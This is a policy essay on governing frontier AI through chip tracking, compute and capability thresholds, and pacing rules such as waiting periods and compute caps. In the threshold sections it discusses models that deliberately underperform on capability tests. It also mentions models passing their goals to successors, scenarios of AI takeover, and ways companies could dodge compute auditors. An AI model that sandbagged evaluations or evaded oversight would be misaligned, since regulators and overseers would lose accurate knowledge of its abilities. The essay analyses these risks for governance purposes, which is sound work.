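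On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, was also concerned about Chinese developers who remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

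Much of the questioning of Jensen Huang concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no customers, then raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean firm. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips it had received, and McGuire found Huang's answers evasive. Huang denies that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

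Inspections have limits too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the scheme allegedly used dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real servers had left the country. They conclude that inspectors should confirm that equipment works and not rely on its labels.

These cases are evidence against any system that relies on paperwork at the time of sale. They are weaker evidence against the draft agreement, which would keep each chip on a register for its whole life and let inspectors watch each transfer. Sellers to Megaspeed had to vet the buyer, but nobody had to report where the chips were a year later. China's incentives would also differ, since it now gains from smuggling but as a member would have promised to stop it. But a register started today would miss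 every chip already smuggled, unless its holder came forward. China would have to declare hardware that its companies had obtained illegally, and the United States would have to decide whether to let them keep it.

Nvidia has since deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. But in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with government. On 16 November the Trump administration began requiring licences for exports of AI chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and barred China from renting large quantities of chips it is not allowed to buy. These rules help somewhat with tracking chips, but they don't give anyone the right to see what a licensed buyer does with them.

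### How far chips resemble enriched uranium

The draft agreement copies the declarations, inspections and supply controls of the nuclear system. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and Scher and colleagues point to its 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals as proof that inspection on this scale is possible. An inspectorate of the same size could plausibly cover the world's very large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 megawatts, many of which do no AI work. If the threshold is lowered to 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 sites, and the draft sets its limit lower still, at 16 chips.

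Uranium is easier to inspect than chips in one important respect. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is, and uranium enriched for a weapon stays that way until somebody dilutes it. A chip that trained a banned model last week looks exactly like one that did only permitted work, so inspectors must either watch chips continuously or have records they can trust.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned. They could do so because the warheads differed. Physical measurements of power use and network traffic might similarly distinguish training from ordinary use. These measurements could not show whether the resulting model was dangerous, which is why the draft sets its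 limit so low.

Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation with chips than with uranium. By the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could exceed its limit in a little over a day, about as long as a country would have to admit a challenge inspection. The number of chips needed for a given capability also falls as algorithms improve, whereas the dangerous amount of uranium is fixed by physics.

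The IAEA's record shows the danger of inspecting only what a state declares. In the 1980s its inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency then began to consider all the information it had about a country, including intelligence from other states. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same lesson for chips, because a register that balances can still leave out a whole data centre.

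### What the lab leaders would have to add

To match the draft's level of detail, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would have to give figures and assign duties that their texts leave out. They would not have to accept a limit of 10^24 FLOP or a ban on research. They could choose a much higher limit, or use chip records only to make sure that no large project escapes testing.

OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence suggested tracking compute and energy use. To turn that into a working proposal, Altman would have to say how large a cluster must be before its owner has to report it, who keeps the register, and whether inspectors may enter the building. His earlier idea of limiting the growth of compute would need a starting figure and a yearly growth rate.

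Hassabis's standards body would need advance notice of large training runs and a way to check that companies had reported them all. To coordinate a slowdown, it would need to quantify what the labs must reduce. His CERN for AGI would need to specify how many chips each member must contribute and set a rule for the chips that remain outside the project.

Amodei has the least to add within the United States, because his embedded evaluators would already be inside the companies. He could require developers to declare how they use their large clusters and have the evaluators check that the totals add up. He would have to add more abroad, where members of his coalition would need a shared register of chips, a right to inspect one another, and an agreed point at which a member that breaks the rules stops receiving chips. China would need some reason to admit inspectors. The draft agreement offers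 continued access to chips, but Amodei wants to deny China that access.

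## Should compute or capability decide who is covered?

Hassabis would use benchmark scores to decide which developers an oversight body covers, and OpenAI now asks for capability-based rules, while Anthropic's June proposal combines a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a test of the developer's finances. Compute is attractive as a measure because a developer knows the figure before training starts, but developers keep learning to build equally capable models with less of it. By December 2026, most of that year's Claude models had used less compute than the threshold in California law.

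### The thresholds already in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The best-known compute rule, the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, uses compute as a stand-in for capability. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass it, but may argue that the model poses no such risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the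 law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI already works under both kinds of rule. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European laws, applies to models above the legal compute thresholds. The company's own Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds.

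### Why start with compute

Timing is the main argument for using compute. A second is that capability tests can miss things, while a FLOP count doesn't depend on how hard the tester tries. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools may later reveal more. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out.

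A developer that wanted to stay outside the rules could exploit this by giving its model few attempts or poor tools, or by training it to fail. The model might also underperform on its own. OpenAI's framework ranks models by how far they could escape human control, and its examples for the lowest of three tiers include a model that "may subtly underperform when instructed". If even models in the lowest tier can do this, a low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

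A developer can't lower a model's FLOP count by making the model underperform on purpose. It can misreport the figure, though, and outsiders would struggle to notice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), who knows the real numbers as Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator relying on those estimates would have erred on the safe side by covering too many models. Even so, a compute threshold can't settle cases near the line without compulsory reporting and someone to check the reports.

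### How quickly a FLOP threshold goes out of date

In the same post, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below SB 53's threshold. The law would still cover Anthropic if any of its models had exceeded the threshold, and the strongest ones may have. The disclosure doesn't show whether any of the models below SB 53's threshold were also below the European one, which is ten times lower.

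In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. In his example, Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then have made training three times as efficient, so a rival using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both of Nesov's numbers are guesses, but they illustrate a sound, if limited, point that a threshold can keep covering the most dangerous models for a while after it has stopped covering most of the frontier.

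How long that lasts depends on algorithmic efficiency, or how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Kaplan believes algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful outside estimate. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study.

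Their first problem was that benchmarks don't last. A test that separated the models of 2021 is too easy for those of 2025, and the new tests are so hard that every old model would score zero. But if models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, B provides a link between A and C. The team collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings, and looked for the set of numbers that best explained them. Each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*, on the same scale:

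score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 3, a model 0.55 units more capable scores 84 per cent. On this scale, the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 measured 1.60 and GPT-5 measured 2.65, and the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year.

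The next step was to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

In this equation, *b* stands for the quality of the methods and *k* for how much capability rises with compute. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share methods and data, so differences between them come mostly from compute. The average *k* was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore match last year's capability with roughly a sixth of the compute (a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168)).

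At that rate, an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP today would require about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. The estimate is very uncertain, however, with a range from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until cost falls below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
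| 1× | Bottom of the range | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 4× | Llama 2 family | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6× | Central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 family | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50× | Top of the range | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which rests on twelve models. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also lacked the data to test their assumption that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs. The sixfold figure describes developers at the frontier. If Anthropic keeps a method secret, a small laboratory can't use it until somebody leaks or rediscovers it, so an outsider might be able to match an ability with compute below the threshold later than the table suggests. I would still not defend a fixed threshold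 meant to last five years, since at any yearly rate above about 1.6, the compute needed for an ability would fall from 10^26 to below 10^25 in that time.

Thresholds on training compute can also become outdated when companies find other ways to improve models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that frontier laws assumed that more pretraining was the way to better models, just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model uses more compute while it answers. A threshold on training compute doesn't count that compute. The warning fitted the models of 2025 well but fits those of 2026 less well, because pretraining has since begun improving quickly again.

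### Moving the line, or adding a second test

Legislators could lower the threshold as methods improve. If methods became six times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years to keep covering the same capability. A developer could complete a run of that size in 100 days with about 130 H100s, for roughly $650,000. The rule would by then apply to many universities and start-ups, so the claim that it burdens only a handful of rich companies would no longer be true.

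Raising the compute threshold would keep the number of covered developers small, but it would exempt models that were at the frontier a few years earlier and are no less dangerous now. A single threshold can't serve every purpose, because it should rise with the size of training runs if the rule is meant to cover the most advanced developers, but fall if the rule is meant to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

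A developer's revenue or research budget doesn't shrink when algorithms improve, which is a good reason to use money as a second test. But California's heaviest duties and Anthropic's proposal apply only to developers that meet both the compute test and the financial one, so a very rich company can avoid them if its models are efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold. Kaplan's disclosure makes that case likely. If meeting either test were enough, a company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research would be covered however little compute its models used. The law would then need an exemption for large firms that build only small specialised systems.

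The European approach seems better to me than using either compute or capability alone. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to be covered, but its developer can contest this, and the Commission can add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm, but only if the Commission finds out about the smaller model from something other than its training compute.

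### Benchmarks and capability indexes

The benchmark thresholds that Hassabis proposed would automatically account for better algorithms, unlike a FLOP threshold. But someone would still have to choose whether to raise or lower them over time. If his standards body raises them each time the leading models improve, an older model that can help with a cyberattack will stop counting as frontier and become exempt, although its abilities haven't changed.

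The secret tests he wants would protect against a developer seeking a high score. But a developer trying to avoid coverage would want a low score, and keeping the questions secret does little to stop a model that has learned to answer badly.

One benchmark also covers only a narrow range of skills, so regulators might prefer an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this by applying the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues to current data. In their original study, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. A threshold set just above them would probably have covered all the leading companies within the same year, which is what a regulator would want.

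A single index score doesn't show what a model is good at. In the same study, Claude models did better than the index predicted at coding and worse at interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models tended the other way. A separate analysis by Greg Burnham found a second pattern in the scores, named "Claudiness", which means being good at code and poor at vision and mathematics. A model could be dangerously good at hacking and still have a middling index score, so separate thresholds for dangerous skills would be a safer basis for coverage decisions than an average.

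Whoever assembles the index can also change the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes it count twice, though no model has changed. Scores vary with the prompt, the software tools around the model and the amount of compute it may use to answer. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index, Anthropic has built an internal version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are its own. That version's scores can't be compared directly with the public ones. A regulator that accepted each company's internal index would be comparing numbers on different scales.

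Tests may also be falling behind the abilities that matter most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure. They work at METR, whose main business is measuring such skills.

### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a yardstick that doesn't require test questions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. Before each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score depends on the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

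Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and its cube root, 1/4, is the model's typical probability for a token. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

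In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a huge amount of text, so progress in prediction is the thing to track. To start that tracking, OpenAI published its own scores going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree not to cross a given level until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The proposal uses the score to set a limit, but the score could also decide which models a rule covers.

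A major advantage of perplexity over a FLOP threshold is that it reflects better algorithms. A developer that reached 0.69 would get the same score even if it used a tenth of the usual compute. Developers also track loss throughout pretraining, and Kaplan notes that it can be used to predict how strong a model will be afterwards. A rule based on it could therefore apply months before release, later than a compute rule but earlier than one based on most benchmarks.

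Comparing two companies' models is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2. The second model has predicted the whole word equally well, but its perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Scoring per character would fix this particular problem.

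The choice of text is a bigger obstacle. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. It kept the sample out of training because a model that has seen the text will predict it too well. OpenAI can hardly share that code with Anthropic, and a model's score on code may be a poor measure of its ability in biology. An industry standard would need text that no lab had trained on, held by someone outside the labs.

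It would also need a very precise measurement. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's models would go from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the older rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that the sample was small. An error of 0.01 would hardly matter to a researcher watching the trend, but it could decide whether a company had to stop.

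The most serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that, by OpenAI's figures, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over much of that period, the company's models rose by more than one unit on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Nearly all of that gain came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A perplexity threshold set just beyond GPT-4 might have missed one of the largest changes in AI so far.

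The score also doesn't show what a model can do. Pachocki admits he doesn't know which capabilities will appear in the window. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a quiz with two possible answers to each question, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and always 90 per cent confident has a perplexity of 1.7. One that is right 90 per cent of the time but always 99.9 per cent confident has a perplexity of 2.0, because its rare mistakes raise the score so much. A developer could therefore stay within a limit by adjusting a model's confidence but not its choices, which would worsen the reported score without making the model any less able.

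Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve too. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and loss, which measures raw prediction, can't show whether that oversight exists.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These measures describe a company's conduct as well as its models, so they would suit a rule on self-improvement better than any capability test. Compute would still matter under such a rule, as evidence of what a company uses its chips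 for.

### Who would take the measurements

All of these measures depend on figures that the developer gets first. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor its three measures, and it has already given outside researchers close access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

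That arrangement may be good enough for a report, but it would be a weak basis for a legal duty. A company that disputed its classification would want to see the numbers, and so would a rival that thought the company had been treated too leniently. A public regulator could see them in confidence, but it needs people who can interpret them. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers were about to begin, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

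With so few people, the order of the tests matters. A compute report is easy to file and arrives before training, so it makes sense as the first filter. Its threshold should be low enough to allow for a year or two of better algorithms. Capability tests could then decide which of those developers take on the more demanding duties, with doubtful results counting against the developer, as OpenAI already counts them against itself. Between these two steps, loss could be used during training to detect that a model is turning out stronger than its FLOP count suggested. A developer below the compute threshold would have to report only if it met one of the other tests, such as a large research budget or a dangerous result in its own evaluations.

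## Can progress be slowed without limiting compute?

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all now accept that AI development might have to slow down, but none of them currently proposes limiting compute to slow it. OpenAI and Amodei want developers to prove that a model is safe before they develop it further. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a new model may help with research, and Anthropic has delayed a training run. Such measures can slow progress, but the best available estimates suggest that Amodei's would delay it by only weeks or months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead cap the share of compute that a company may spend on making models more capable, which might delay progress by about a year. Whichever method a government chose, auditors would need records of how companies use their chips.

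### The July letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published a week later. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists a report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

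That request doesn't mention compute. The technical tools could equally be ways of accounting for chips or better tests of what models can do. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but didn't choose a method, which probably made it easier for people at rival companies to agree. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". He expects governments to try pacing soon anyway, and fears they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

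### Where each method acts

AI research needs someone to think of ideas and write the code, and chips to test whether the ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two:

research speed ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the compute available for research. Recursive self-improvement works mainly by increasing *L*. Each new model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner.

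A waiting period temporarily holds down *L*. Suppose a new model would double a lab's research labour. With the same chips, research would then go 2^0.55 times as fast, or about 46 per cent faster. During a 60-day wait, the lab would do 60 days' work at the old speed instead of the equivalent of 88. Once it could use the new model, it would make up the missing 28 days' work in 19 days. The wait therefore delays research by only 19 days, because the lab can keep using its older model in the meantime. If the new model would quadruple research labour, the same wait would delay research by 32 days. The rule causes the longest delays when models are improving fastest, which is also when self-improvement is most dangerous.

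Delaying a training run postpones the next rise in *L*, but researchers keep testing ideas, perhaps on the chips the run would have used. When the run starts, it benefits from what they have learned. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls these unused improvements a "software overhang". He warns that the overhang could cause a burst of progress once training resumes, and that China could steal it before then.

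A cap on research compute lowers *C* at once. If a company cut its research compute from 64 per cent of its chips to 15 per cent and kept labour unchanged, research would slow to an estimated 52 per cent of its former speed, based on the formula. In practice it would slow further, because AI systems that do research also run on chips, and the compute they use would count towards the cap.

Requiring proof of safety changes neither *L* nor *C* until a model reaches the threshold. The developer must then stop until it can show that the model is safe. If the rule covers models used inside the company, it could halt the self-improvement loop, whereas a waiting period only slows each cycle.

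### How much time Anthropic's steps would gain

On 1 December, the day after Amodei published his proposals, Lifland reported what the AI Futures Project's model implied about them. The model simulates AI research as a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up work on its successor. The first relevant milestone is when AI matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and the second is when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

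| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group assumed that the longer waiting period would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, so Amodei's narrower rule would probably achieve less. The figures for 14 days depend on the company keeping to the rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

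In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same model to estimate delays to the arrival of superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Each delay is longer than the wait because the wait recurs with each generation of AI models. These results are close to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, since any mistake in the model would affect both.

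Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would give researchers about four months, not the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. A much longer wait might do better. In August the AI Futures Project suggested barring companies from using any model for AI research until nine months after its training.

### The case for capping research compute

In November two members of the group proposed capping the share of compute that a company spends on improving AI capabilities (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). The cap would cover training stronger models, running experiments, preparing data and using AI models for any of this work. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and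 say they are not very confident in any detail. They expect that a year would not be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

A company could move compute from capabilities research to other uses and still own as many chips as it liked. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. After the reallocation, it would spend about 20 per cent on capabilities research and 51 per cent on serving customers. This would cost the company much less than switching its chips off, because they would still earn money.

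Unlike a FLOP threshold for training runs, the cap would also restrict the experiments developers use to find better algorithms, so it would slow the process that makes training thresholds go out of date. But because the cap is a share of a company's compute, it loosens as the company buys chips. If the company's stock doubled every year, then after about two years a 15 per cent share would be as much compute as 64 per cent is now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests avoiding this by fixing research compute at 10 per cent of the company's compute spending at the end of 2026, or even at zero.

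Some evidence suggests that research compute matters this much. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If so, limiting those chips would remove a large part of the acceleration. However, Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic responded this way, and the argument is not based on a record of its chip use.

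In August, the AI Futures Project observed that a constant compute cap gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, although extra time is worth more later, when the dangers are greater and the models can help with safety research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a forum post from the same group, rates caps as about as good as long waiting periods or slightly better. It recommends using both if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period does more later on. The post responds to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who would rather block companies from using new models internally.

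A different doubt is whether slowing capabilities research is the best way to reduce the danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking chips for safety research from customers with taking them from capabilities research. In one scenario, a lab going at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts this to 51 per cent without delaying any capability. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on how much extra chips improve safety, which nobody knows. But it suggests that Larsen and Dean's example company, which gives most of the freed compute to customers, may be using it for the wrong purpose.

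### The case for proof of safety

Under what Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, a company can deploy a model only after arguing convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei prefers this general approach to compute caps, and OpenAI proposed something similar in September for reinforcement learning runs.

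A limit on risk targets the danger directly, while a compute cap slows harmless research as much as dangerous research. A risk limit also rewards companies for making safer choices. For example, a company might accept a less efficient design because people can read the model's reasoning, which makes auditors more likely to approve it. And if a company catches a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the useful response is to withdraw that model, which a compute cap would not require. For reasons like these, the AI Futures Project wrote in August that its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk enforced by independent assessors.

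Its example shows how hard it would be to set such a limit. The group supposed that a full-speed transition from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of an AI takeover. It thought regulation might reduce this risk to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China, and calculated that three companies could each be allowed a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. Over 18 months, those risks compound to about 42 per cent. If the slowdown stretched the transition to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of 60 per cent, so regulators would have to tighten it as they gained time. For comparison, the group notes that the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

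Westover's main objection is that nobody yet knows how to show, even in theory, that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and they might approve dangerous models. A regulator could also favour one company over another, which is harder with a cap that applies equally to all.

Westover adds that if a company waits to slow down until it has a dangerous model, it may be too late. Its algorithms could be stolen before it has built anything that auditors would block. Rivals also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious. But he concedes that safety cases could also delay development for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

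The disagreement is mostly about timing. Westover agrees that risk assessments should eventually help set the pace, and the AI Futures Project said in August that its ideal system would need more preparation. The case for gates gets stronger as the science of assessing risk improves, but that science is now weak. A company can already count its chips, which favours a cap or a long waiting period as the first step.

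The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, offers a compromise. IFP would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, policy would encourage it to move compute and staff into safety work or new uses for existing AI. Companies would lose nothing before then, but someone would have to recognise the danger in time.

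### What auditors would have to check

To check a cap, auditors would start with a log of every job on the company's chips, showing who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Safety research that also made models more capable would count towards the cap. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as harmless.

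A company could cheat by misclassifying jobs or by running some of them on another firm's chips. On the website that carries the full proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

The AI Futures Project suggested another way to deal with research that is hard to classify. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish its code and results, with a few exceptions. A lab that used this compute for capabilities research would help its competitors, because they could use the published work. But a lab might also keep its best models and methods out of its safety work to avoid disclosing them.

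A waiting period looks easier to check, because an auditor needs only a date for each model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that companies give an auditor a "hash" of each model, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact numbers that make up the model. The company could use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. If the company changed the model, the fingerprint would no longer match.

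If the company runs an unfiled copy on chips the auditor doesn't know about, the fingerprint can't reveal it. Lifland therefore argues that even a waiting period requires a full account of the company's compute. Auditors would also have to look outside the company, because if it had already released the new model to customers, a contractor could use the model for AI research and send back the results.

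Delayed training runs and safety gates share the weakness that an auditor who orders a company to stop training must be able to confirm that no cluster is still training. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors with government backing could do this within the United States. It would be much harder between rival countries. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) predicts that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

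### Weeks gained in a race measured in months

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day waiting period so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before losing control of them. The waits would then add up to 84 days of delay, assuming no research happens during them. He compares Amodei to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors do.

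Lifland is more welcoming but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. Mowshowitz calls even the standard that Anthropic wants its rivals to match "woefully inadequate".

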